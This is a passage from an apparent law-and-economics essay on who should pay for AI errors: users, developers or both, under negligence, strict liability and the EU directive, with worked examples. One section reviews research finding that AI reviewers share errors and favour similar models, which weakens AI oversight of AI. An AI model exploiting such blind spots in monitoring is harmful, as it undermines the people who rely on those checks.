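Courts and legislatures may demand checking anyway. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and override their output. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that legislators who require a task people cannot reliably perform are in effect "mandating a breach of duty". Merely operating the system then becomes a "constructive breach", and the person assigned to watch it takes the blame. Htin's example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming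 a television show, with negligent homicide.

Htin acknowledges the obvious reply, based on the Hand formula. If checking is impossible, its burden is unlimited, so no expected harm can exceed it and the user is not negligent. This is a good answer in an ordinary negligence case, where the court weighs the burden, but a weaker one where a statute has already fixed the duty, because American courts can treat violating a safety statute as negligence without weighing the burden again. Htin adds that hindsight can have a similar effect without a statute. After an accident, a court that cannot reconstruct why the AI failed may infer that someone must have omitted a precaution.

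Suppose a court requires the $400 check. The firm will skip it, because paying $200 a draft in damages is cheaper. The firm then behaves exactly as it would under strict liability, and the net gain is $50,000. Under the correct standard of care, which allows the firm to skip the check, the net gain is zero. Setting the standard too high therefore improves the outcome, because the firm has to pay for the harm and so uses the AI less.

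The result changes if the firm is liable only for the harm that a check would have prevented. Hand applied an early version of this limit in *Carroll Towing*, when he made the barge's owner pay only towards the sinking. In the standard example, a check prevents 80% of the harm, so a firm that ignores the $400 standard pays $160 a draft. Over 600 drafts, the net gain is $48,000.

Limiting damages this way also protects firms from standards that are only slightly too demanding. Suppose k is $180 and a court wrongly requires a check. A firm facing full damages of $200 will comply, spending $180 to avert $160 of harm, but a firm facing only $160 in damages will rightly refuse. The limit makes the firm compare the cost of a check with the harm it averts, even when the court has misjudged that comparison.

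When no check would find the error, though, the preventable harm is zero, and so are the damages. A standard that users cannot meet therefore works like strict liability only if the check is unaffordable, or if courts ignore the rule limiting damages to preventable harm. If the check is useless and courts apply that rule, the firm again produces all 1,000 drafts.

Applying the limit case by case is also difficult, because nobody can tell whether a check that never took place would have caught a particular error. Civil courts usually ask whether the check would more likely than not have caught it. With an 80% catch rate, every claimant meets that standard and is compensated in full, so the firm expects to pay $200 a draft, although the check would have averted only $160 of harm. With a 40% catch rate, no claimant meets it, and the firm pays nothing for skipping a check that would have averted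 $80 of harm. Awarding each claimant a share of the loss equal to the catch rate would avoid both the overpayment and the underpayment. Some American courts already do something similar for patients whose doctors' negligence deprived them of a chance of recovery.

### When using the AI is the careless act

Under Selbst's argument, courts can find fault with uncheckable AI only by holding that using it was careless, and to decide that, a court would need to compare the AI with an alternative. Compared with the clerk described earlier, whose error rate is 0.5%, the unchecked AI saves the firm $100 a draft but adds $150 of expected harm, so using it is negligent under the Hand formula. The improved system saves $70 after the firm pays for the improvement and adds only $50 of expected harm, so using it is reasonable.

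Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a simpler test. An AI would count as negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of work. A court could apply this test without knowing how the AI works or what a check costs, and the standard would tighten as systems improved. But the test doesn't account for what the AI saves, and its result depends on who else is in the market. If AI systems with a 2% error rate wrote nine drafts in ten and clerks with a 0.5% error rate wrote the rest, the combined rate would be 1.85%. A new system with a 1.5% error rate would pass, although its drafts were wrong three times as often as a clerk's.

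If choosing an AI system can itself be negligent, a firm can no longer escape liability by choosing one that nobody can check. Htin would treat the use of a "black box" in high-stakes work as a breach in itself, unless people have aids to help them interpret its output.

This makes negligence a test of the activity itself, which courts normally avoid judging and can judge only roughly. A court can compare two ways of writing the same report, but it has no good way to tell whether the report was worth writing. If it approves using the AI, the firm uses it for every draft, including those worth $5. If it finds using the AI negligent, the firm owes damages on every harmful draft, including those from jobs where the AI was clearly worthwhile. Under strict liability, the firm decides for itself which uses are worthwhile, and the court doesn't have to rule on them.

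There is also the practical objection that the user often did not choose the AI. Selbst notes that by the time a user can act reasonably or unreasonably, someone has already decided to use it. This is a reason to place the duty on the hospital or firm, as Htin does, who would require organisations that deploy AI to design work so that people can oversee it. For example, a court system might make judges record their reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score, and a hospital might train staff on simulated failures. A court can weigh these steps because their cost is knowable, but it cannot weigh a demand for constant vigilance in the same way.

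### Buying records instead of checks

The example so far assumes that the court knows whether the firm checked. Suppose instead that the court sees only a log in which an employee has ticked a box marked "reviewed", and that filling in the log costs $5 a draft. A real check costs $50 and would not improve the firm's position in court, so the firm pays for the log and skips the check. Third parties still bear $200, and the total is $205 a draft, which is worse than having no rule.

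The AI Act's oversight duty is vulnerable to this problem. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the duty requires the overseer to be actually capable of overriding the system. Outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained an overseer. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls procedure a poor proxy for capability. Courts and regulators have yet to test the duty for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, because the EU postponed the relevant obligations from August 2026 to December 2027.

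Records are more useful when they contain facts that are hard to fake and do not depend on anyone's attention. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that the operator of an AI system file a record of how long the system's approval lasts, how closely the operator will monitor it and what will replace it if it fails. An operator who ran the system after its approval expired, or after an alarm, would breach a duty recorded in advance. A court could establish this from dates and alarm logs, as it could with an aircraft that had missed required maintenance, but the same method would not prove that a doctor had examined a scan carefully.

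Firms could prove the quality of human checks too, by planting known errors among the drafts and recording how many their reviewers find. A reviewer who approves drafts without reading them would find none. The court would then know what share of the planted errors reviewers caught across many drafts, though it still could not tell whether anyone had read the draft in dispute. The result would be credible only if an outsider planted the errors.

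Safe harbours, which protect a company that follows a recognised standard, carry the same risk as the log. Texas already gives developers such protection if they comply with the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Htin would extend the idea and presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can produce the framework's documentation. Companies would know what the law expected, but whether anyone became safer would depend on how closely the documentation tracked the error rate.

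### Does a second AI count as a check?

A firm could have another AI model review each draft for perhaps $1. If that counts as due care, firms could afford to meet their duty even for output that is expensive for people to check. The review is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

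p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the reviewing model would make an error on 2% of drafts, and flags every error that it would not have made. The last column below gives the value of adding a human check that catches 80% of the remaining errors.

| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong | Expected harm after AI review | Value of a further human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | $4 | $3 |
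| 0.25 | 0.53% | $53 | $42 |
| 0.39 | 0.80% | $80 | $64 |
| 1 | 2% | $200 | $160 |

Human checking would be almost pointless after a review by a model with independent errors, while a review by a model that shared every error would be useless. The two middle rows use measured correlations. Gorbett and colleagues found about 0.25 for the written answers of open-weight models judging the same factual claims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 between pairs of leading models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Due care still requires a $50 human check after an AI review when the correlation is above about 0.30, and the measured values fall on both sides of that threshold. They also come from much harder tests, on which Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, so they are only a rough guide to reports that are 98% accurate.

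Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli had nine models from seven families vote on each answer and found that together they carried about as much information as two independent voters. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A court should therefore give little weight to a firm's evidence that several models approved a draft.

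Two studies from 2025 suggest that the problem grows as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. When models judged other models' answers, they also gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate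 pairs agreed more often on wrong answers, including pairs from different companies.

A court might respond by requiring the reviewer to come from a different developer, but the evidence for that is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The reviewer's accuracy mattered at least as much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Song could not separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

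Both of Song's figures are well below the 80% assumed for a human check. If the better pair did as well on the firm's reports, $87 of expected harm would remain and a $50 human check would still be worth making. Newer models may find more. AI review is still useful despite shared errors. At a dollar a draft, it would be careless to omit it even if it caught only a tenth of the errors. The danger is that a user treats agreement between models as proof and drops a human check that was still worthwhile, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes as false confidence. Courts could guard against this by crediting an AI review only with the catch rate measured on similar work.

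Software that looks up each citation in a legal database does not share the language model's errors, but it can confirm only that a case exists, not that the case supports the argument. Even formal proof checking has a similar limit. *Grading the Graders* (2026) observes that a proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, but the statement being proved may still be the wrong one.

### The duties of lawyers and doctors

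American lawyers already work under something close to a negligence rule for AI. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) set out the main duties in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. Lawyers must be competent, which includes understanding the technology's risks. They must also be diligent, which Restrepo and colleagues take to require verifying every citation and quotation in AI-assisted work. Partners must supervise how their juniors use AI. In federal court, Rule 11 requires lawyers to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that their filings rest on existing law. None of these duties forbids using AI or makes the lawyer responsible for every error.

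Many courts have now spelled out what a reasonable inquiry includes. Under a Florida rule described in the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, a lawyer who signs a pleading represents that they have verified the legal authorities, including any that AI produced. Connecticut's judges require independent verification of AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence, and threaten sanctions that could end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reported in November that the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit now requires human review of every filing that uses AI, so a second model's approval will not be enough there.

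These rules fit the model well for invented citations. Looking up a case takes minutes and a false one can make a client lose the lawsuit, so the Hand formula clearly requires the check. A judge can also detect the breach without a log, because if a cited case does not exist, either nobody looked it up or somebody ignored the result. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) says that lawyers in New York's courts need not disclose their use of AI but must verify every citation and keep a record of having done so. A record that includes a copy of each source would be hard to produce without opening the source.

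A judge cannot infer from other errors that the lawyer failed to check. For example, a brief may cite a real case for something it does not quite hold, or omit the best argument. Connecticut's duty also covers evidence that AI produced. If that included a summary of thousands of documents, full verification could take more work than the summary saved, and lawyers would have to give up the tool, redo the work themselves or claim to have verified the summary when they had not.

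Malpractice suits and court sanctions both enforce these duties. A client who sues for malpractice must prove a breach, causation and damages, so liability is limited to preventable harm. If the client's argument would have failed anyway, a fake citation supporting it may have done the client little harm. Court sanctions don't depend on the client's loss, so they can deter careless filing where a malpractice claim would fail, but they aren't automatic. Restrepo and colleagues note that the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented, depended on the lawyers' bad faith in defending the citations. They also note that in *United States v. Cohen* the court found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

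Doctors also remain responsible when they use AI. Selbst explains that courts treat a doctor's reliance on a tool as a question of malpractice, and expect doctors to understand their tools well enough to use them with due care. But doctors usually cannot look up the right answer as a lawyer looks up a case. A radiologist can spend time re-reading a scan if the AI reports something visible, but there may be nothing to re-read when the AI predicts a patient's risk from hundreds of variables.

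American courts have also traditionally let professional custom define due care in medicine, whereas the Hand formula would weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it is expected to prevent. If most radiologists re-read every scan that the AI marks as clear, one who doesn't is negligent. If most stop doing so, the duty weakens, whether or not the second reading justified the effort. A doctor who gives the customary treatment is fairly safe from liability whatever the AI advised, while one who departs from custom on the AI's advice bears the legal risk personally. This encourages doctors to follow the AI when it confirms what they would have done anyway and to ignore it when its advice is new.

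## Strict liability for the developer

If the developer pays for every error that reaches a third party, it owes $200 a draft in damages for the original system in the standard example. Halving the error rate costs $30 a draft and saves $100, so the developer makes the improvement even though users can't see it, which it would not do under user liability. But the firm using the system now owes nothing for a bad draft and gains nothing by checking, so it sends every draft out unread. The total cost is $130 a draft, with $30 spent on accuracy and $100 in harm.

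| Cost of a check | Total under user liability | Total under developer liability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $90 | $130 |
| $90 | $130 | $130 |
| $120 | $160 | $130 |
| $200 | $200 | $130 |
| No check works | $200 | $130 |

The cost of a check, k, does not affect the last column because nobody checks. Developer liability is the better rule only when k is above $90. The harder the output is to check, the less society loses when users stop checking, so the case for this rule is strongest for output that users cannot verify.

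When checks are cheap, the developer and the firm could in principle negotiate a better result. A check on the improved system saves the developer $80 in expected damages. If the check costs the firm k = $50, the developer could pay the firm $60 to make it, and both would gain. But the developer would need to know that the firm had actually read the draft, which a ticked box does not prove.

### Users with a reputation to lose

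Users have a reason to check AI outputs even when they don't owe damages. A surgeon whose patient dies loses referrals no matter who pays the compensation. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, this is the loss d, which the user suffers under either liability rule.

In their illustrative figures, three cases in ten are bad and d is 4. A user who takes the risk without knowing whether the case is bad expects to lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in reputation and to gain 4. If the developer pays the damages, the user therefore follows every favourable signal without checking. If d is 20 instead, the expected loss of reputation is 6, which exceeds the gain, so the user wants to know whether a favourable signal is a hallucination. The user then checks at accuracies between about 0.10 and 0.83, even though the developer would pay for any harm to the client. A liable user with the same reputation at stake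 would check between about 0.25 and 0.96.

The two ranges differ at both ends, which gives the main result of Proposition 1. Between 0.83 and 0.96, a user whose developer is liable trusts signals without checking them, although they are still worth checking. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the same user checks too much. The system is so unreliable in this range that it would be best to ignore it and take the safe option, but the user checks the signal and takes the risk if nothing looks wrong, because the developer will pay the client for any harm.

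According to Proposition 1, developer liability can also make a user too cautious. A user who expects not to check, and who fears for their reputation, might avoid an AI that a liable user would buy and check. This part of the proposition seems to be a mistake. For a given system at a given price, moving the damages to the developer makes every option at least as attractive to the user as before, so if using the system with checks was worthwhile for a liable user, it remains worthwhile for one who isn't liable. The conditions in the proof can hold only if a check catches more than 100% of hallucinations. Users can still end up without the AI, because a developer that expects to pay damages for reckless use can set a price higher than any user will pay.

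### Which rule does better

Checks by users also weaken the developer's reason to invest in accuracy. In the standard example, halving the error rate saves the developer $100 a draft if nobody checks, but only $20 if the firm does. De Chiara and colleagues prove the same result in their Lemma 1. With their figures, raising accuracy by 0.01 saves the developer 0.03 in expected damages if users do not check and 0.006 if they do. A developer starting from an accuracy of 0.50 would raise it to 0.63 without checks and to 0.53 with them.

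Even the larger investment is too small. Without checks, an extra 0.01 of accuracy is worth 0.044 in total, including the user's gain from better advice. The developer considers only the damages it avoids, so it stops at an accuracy of 0.63, below the optimum of 0.70.

The table compares the two rules using the original figures, with d at 4. Net value is the value of each use minus harm, checking and investment.

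| Baseline accuracy | Net value, user liability | Accuracy reached, developer liability | Net value, developer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Not sold | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 1.89 | 0.85 | 1.98 |
| 0.90 | 2.36 | 0.98 | 2.60 |

User liability does better than developer liability until the baseline reaches about 0.65, because checks prevent a lot of harm at low baselines. A liable user would keep checking up to a baseline of 0.89, and those checks are worth making given the system they have. But between 0.65 and 0.89, the improvement that developer liability brings about is worth more than the checks.

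Under Proposition 2, user liability can do strictly better than developer liability only if checking is worth its cost and the baseline accuracy lies in the range where a liable user checks. That range contains a level of accuracy above which developer liability is always better. De Chiara and colleagues infer that the best rule may change over time, from user liability while a technology is crude to developer liability once it is good.

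A legislature would find this hard to apply, because the same model may summarise contracts very accurately and read X-rays poorly. The result also depends on users being unable to see how accurate the system is.

Reputation strengthens the case for developer liability. If d is 20, developer liability does at least as well as user liability at every baseline, because most users still check for their own sake and the developer also invests. User liability is therefore most useful for users who lose little when a client is harmed, such as a firm that deals with each client only once.

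Proposition 5 covers activities that are worth undertaking even without advice. With the original figures, these are activities in which fewer than one case in six is bad. One example is a routine treatment that helps most patients, where the doctor uses AI to pick out the exceptions. The doctor goes ahead after a favourable signal without checking it, whoever is liable. A doctor who goes ahead after an unfavourable signal is liable under both rules, because this goes against the AI's advice. Doctors therefore behave the same way under both rules, and only developer liability improves the system.

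### When improvement backfires

According to Proposition 3, a more accurate baseline can lower the total value of using the AI under developer liability, and better checkers can lower the system's accuracy. The standard example shows how this can happen when the firm has a reputation to protect.

Suppose each harmful draft costs the firm $5,000 in goodwill, on top of the $10,000 loss to the third party, and a check costs $75. With the original system, a check saves the firm $80 in goodwill, so a firm that expects that system will check. The developer then has no reason to spend $30 on an improvement that would save it $20. The total cost, including lost goodwill, is $135 a draft.

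Now suppose that public research lowers the original error rate from 2% to 1.8% at no cost to anyone. A check now saves the firm only $72, so it stops checking, though it would continue if it were liable. The developer now faces the full damages and halves the error rate to 0.9%, but without checks this leaves $90 of harm and $45 of lost goodwill. With the $30 investment, each draft costs society $165, which is $30 more than before the research.

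Training checkers to catch more errors can raise the total cost. Suppose the goodwill at stake is $20,000 and a check costs $300. If checks catch 70% of errors, checking the original system saves the firm only $280, so the firm does not check. The developer improves the system, and the total cost is $330. If training raises the catch rate to 80%, checking the original system saves $320, so a firm that expects that system will check. The developer knows this and leaves the system alone, and the total cost rises to $420, most of it spent on checking. The better outcome is still possible, because if the firm trusted the developer to improve the system, it would not check and the developer would improve it, but the firm cannot see which system it has bought.

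A stronger concern for reputation can have a similar effect. Users who fear for their reputation will not follow the AI until it reaches a certain accuracy. If the developer's own savings do not justify reaching that accuracy, the developer has no customers and no reason to invest at all, even where a larger investment would have been worthwhile.

### How damages enter the price

Under user liability, the firm considers the harm each time it decides whether to produce a draft. If the developer is liable instead, the firm considers only the price of the AI, so how the developer charges determines how much the firm uses the AI.

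Suppose competition keeps the price at cost and the developer charges for each draft. The price then includes $130 for the cost of accuracy and damages, and the firm produces only the 675 drafts worth more than $130. This is the right number for a system that nobody checks. The net gain to society is about $91,000.

If the developer sells a flat subscription instead, it has to charge about $130,000 a year to cover its costs. The firm still buys, because the drafts are worth $200,000 to it. But the subscription gives the firm no reason to limit the number of drafts, so it produces all 1,000, including the 325 that are worth less than the $130 each one costs. The net gain falls to $70,000, even though the developer has collected enough to pay every victim.

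| Cost of a check | User liability | Developer liability, price per draft | Developer liability, subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $120,000 | $91,000 | $70,000 |
| $120 | $72,000 | $91,000 | $70,000 |
| $200, or no check works | $50,000 | $91,000 | $70,000 |

With subscriptions, k must exceed about $123, rather than $90, for developer liability to do better than user liability. De Chiara and colleagues mention that developers often sell access by subscription, but each user in their model uses the AI only once, so the difference does not arise.

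A price per draft works well only if the harm from an error is similar across customers. Suppose half the drafts go to clients who would lose $10,000 from an error and half to clients who would lose $100. On the improved system, the expected harm per draft is $100 for the first group and $1 for the second. A developer that cannot tell the two groups apart has to add about $50 to the price of every draft. That is too little to restrain the dangerous uses but enough to discourage many harmless ones. Developers can reduce the problem by selling separate products for medicine or law at higher prices. User liability avoids the problem, provided users know what their own clients stand to lose.

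### What counts as a defect

No legal system makes AI developers pay for every error. The closest existing law is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay without proof of fault, but only if the product was defective. How strict the rule is therefore depends on what a court calls a defect.

If every harmful error counts as a defect, the results are those given above. If a product is defective only when a safer design would have been worth its cost, a court has to compare the $30 improvement with the $100 of harm it prevents. The original system is defective and the improved one is not, so the developer makes the improvement and owes nothing for the remaining errors. It invests the right amount, but the price per draft now includes only the $30 and not the loss from those errors. The firm produces 925 drafts and the net gain is about $79,000. This is in effect a negligence rule for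 developers, and as usual under such a rule, the remaining loss does not limit use.

A court could also compare the system with others on the market. If most of them have a 2% error rate, the system would pass. The developer would then have no reason to improve it, and the outcome would be the same as with no liability.

American law moved towards the cost comparison in 1998. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a technology policy essay, explains that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for judges, adopted a test for design defects that weighs risk against utility. Strict liability remains for manufacturing defects, where a single item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. AI errors fit that category poorly, because the same model writes both the invented citations and the correct drafts, and it is designed to produce plausible text.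 A claimant will usually have to argue that the design was bad, which means showing what a better one would have achieved and at what cost.

### The European directive

The EU's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853 (European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats an AI provider as a manufacturer. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

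Austria, at least, will be late in adopting the new rules. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, counts as new. Developers replace their models often, so the new rules should soon cover most systems in use.

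Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, judged by what the general public would expect and not by the injured person's own hopes. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A developer whose product has a 2% error rate could therefore point out that a rival product's 1% rate does not by itself prove a defect.

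Other provisions bring the rule closer to strict liability:

- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A notice telling users to verify the output would therefore not be enough if the system is otherwise defective.
- A court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut the presumption.
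- The developer owes an injured person the full amount even if someone else's act or omission contributed. A doctor's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though national law may let the developer recover a share from the doctor.

Developers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is unlikely to help much with hallucinations, because developers know that their models produce them, even if nobody can predict which answers will be wrong.

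The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, so the user still has reasons to check the AI's output. A patient can still sue the doctor for negligence.

The larger limit is on the kinds of loss covered. The European Union's directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. The directive would therefore not cover the $10,000 error in the standard example if it cost the client only money, nor would it cover a bad tax calculation or a wrongly rejected job application. It would cover a misread scan that injures a patient. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes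 the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

It is also unclear what counts as the product. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that a wrong diagnosis on a screen is also information. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that generated it. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because the preamble describes software as capable of causing damage through its execution, but courts will have to decide.

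According to De Chiara and colleagues, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have introduced a presumption of fault against operators for a broad range of damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. For now, someone who loses only money through an AI error in Europe has to rely on national law.

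### Claims against developers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent statute, so courts are applying general tort law case by case. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that general rules on harm and fraud have coped with earlier technologies and that laws written for a single technology soon become outdated. Hyperdimensional, by contrast, warns that judges could impose strict liability on AI without any legislature voting for it. Software has mostly escaped tort liability so far, partly because tort law deals mainly with physical harm and partly because nobody has settled what careful software development requires. The essay points to signs that this protection is weakening, including litigation over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed.

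Claims against AI developers multiplied in 2026. In June, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled, and that courts had refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. That statute protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

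Most of these cases concern what chatbots said to vulnerable people, but two are about advice that the user could not easily verify. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. In both cases, the user was the person harmed. De Chiara and colleagues note that when users bear all of the harm, they have the same incentives under no liability rule as under user liability. They have a strong reason to be careful, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. Developer liability would give it one. Such liability might also make some people less likely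 to ask a doctor, though fear for their own health should limit that effect.

OpenAI's defence in another case shows how far American law still is from strict liability. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Neither argument would matter under pure strict liability. The parties also disagree about whether constitutional free speech protection covers the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This resembles the European question of whether AI output is a product or information. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes other families' claims before a San Francisco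 court, which in late 2026 had not decided whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

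## Splitting the damages between developer and user

If the user pays for every error, the developer has no reason to improve a system whose accuracy users can't see. If the developer pays, the user has little reason to check. Dividing the damages gives both something to lose, but the two shares have to add up to the whole loss, so increasing one party's share reduces the other's.

Let s be the share of the damages paid by the user, here a firm, and 1 − s the developer's share. In the standard example, a check on the original system averts $160 of expected harm but saves the firm only s × $160. A check on the improved system saves the firm s × $80. If nobody checks, the developer's $30 improvement averts $100 of harm and saves the developer (1 − s) × $100, so the developer makes it only if s is below 0.7. If the firm checks, the improvement averts only $20 of harm, which is less than its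 cost, so the developer never makes it.

Splitting the damages can therefore cost society more than making either party pay them all. Suppose a check costs $120 and the firm bears 72% of the damages. A check would save the firm about $115, and the improvement would save the developer $28. Neither party saves enough to justify acting, so each draft costs society $200, the same as with no liability. That cost would be $160 if the firm paid all the damages and $130 if the developer did.

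### One share, two outcomes

If a check costs $50, a firm that expects the original system, with its 2% error rate, checks the output when s is above about 0.31. A firm that expects the improved system checks only when s is above 0.625.

| User's share | Check costs $50 | No check works |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Accuracy only, $130 | Accuracy only, $130 |
| 0.31 to 0.625 | Checking only, $90, or accuracy only, $130 | Accuracy only, $130 |
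| 0.625 to 0.7 | Checking only, $90 | Accuracy only, $130 |
| Above 0.7 | Checking only, $90 | Neither, $200 |

When the firm's share of the damages is between 0.31 and 0.625, the result depends on which system the firm expects. Under an equal split, a firm that expects the original system checks, because a check saves it $80. The improvement, which costs the developer $30, would then save the developer only $10, so the developer keeps the original system, as the firm expected. If the firm expects the improved system, a check saves it only $40, so it doesn't check. The improvement then saves the developer $50, so the developer makes it, again as the firm expected. This second outcome costs $40 more per draft, but neither party gains by changing only its own choice.

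Setting the firm's share between 0.625 and 0.7 gives the lowest attainable total in both columns. A court would be unlikely to find such a narrow band, because it would need to know what a check costs, how many errors it catches, and what better accuracy costs. The band would disappear if checks caught 70% of errors instead of 80%, because the firm would then need a share above 0.71 before it was sure to check. It would also disappear if the improvement cost $40 instead of $30, because the developer would then make it only if the firm's share were below 0.6.

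The band is wider when checks are cheap. At $20 a check, it runs from 0.25 to 0.7, and an equal split works well. Above $56 a check, no share is sure to give the best result for both output that users can check and output they can't.

The example also makes sharing look better than it usually would, because each party either acts or doesn't. Bearing 65% of the damages is enough to make a $50 check worthwhile for the firm, so it doesn't need to bear the rest. But care is usually a matter of degree. If another half-hour of reading costs $50 and averts $60 of harm, a firm that bears 65% of the damages saves only $39 and stops reading. When both parties can always do a little more, any split leaves both doing too little, unless the price of the AI makes up the difference.

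Sharing the damages does help with one problem of developer liability, which is that a firm with a flat subscription ignores the damages the developer pays and so produces too many drafts. If no check works and the firm bears 65% of the damages, it takes into account $65 of the $130 that each draft costs society. It then produces about 838 drafts, for a net gain of about $86,000, compared with $70,000 if the developer pays all the damages.

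### Users who trust the AI too much

So far the firm has guessed the error rate correctly. Suppose instead that it believes the original system makes a costly error in only 0.5% of drafts. A $50 check then seems to prevent only $40 of harm, so the firm skips it even when it is fully liable. It also produces 875 drafts, because it expects to pay $50 a draft in damages instead of $200, and the net gain is only about $22,000. The firm would expect four or five claims a year and receive 17 or 18, so it should correct its belief unless errors take a long time to surface.

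*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models this kind of overtrust. An AI makes a prediction, and if it is favourable, the user can go ahead with a risky decision. The user can first exert "judgment", which means working out whether the decision would pay off if the prediction is right, without testing the prediction itself. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor considers whether this patient would benefit from intensive treatment. If not, the doctor drops the treatment, which also prevents the harm it would have done if the prediction was wrong. Judgment can therefore reduce harm even when the user cannot verify the AI's output. A court cannot require judgment, however, because it happens in the user's head.

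Users in this model can see when a system improves, so the developer can charge more for each improvement. Full user liability is therefore best if users do not overtrust the system. De Chiara and colleagues also found full user liability best when accuracy is publicly known.

Overtrust distorts the price that users will pay for an AI system. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest one formula in which perceived accuracy lies somewhere between the true accuracy and the highest attainable. If it lies halfway and the highest attainable is 100%, a user takes a 90% accurate system to be 95% accurate, and a 92% accurate one to be 96% accurate. The user therefore perceives a two-point improvement as one point. A fully liable user will pay for only half of the harm that the improvement averts, so the developer invests too little. The user also pays a 95% accurate system's price for a 90% accurate one, and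 loses money on average. A monopolist has no reason to correct the mistake, though a competitor might want to tell customers about a rival's errors.

Moving part of the loss to the developer reduces this distortion. The developer counts its own share of the averted harm in full, and counts the user's share through the price, at half value. It therefore counts half of the averted harm under full user liability, three quarters under an equal split, and all of it under full developer liability.

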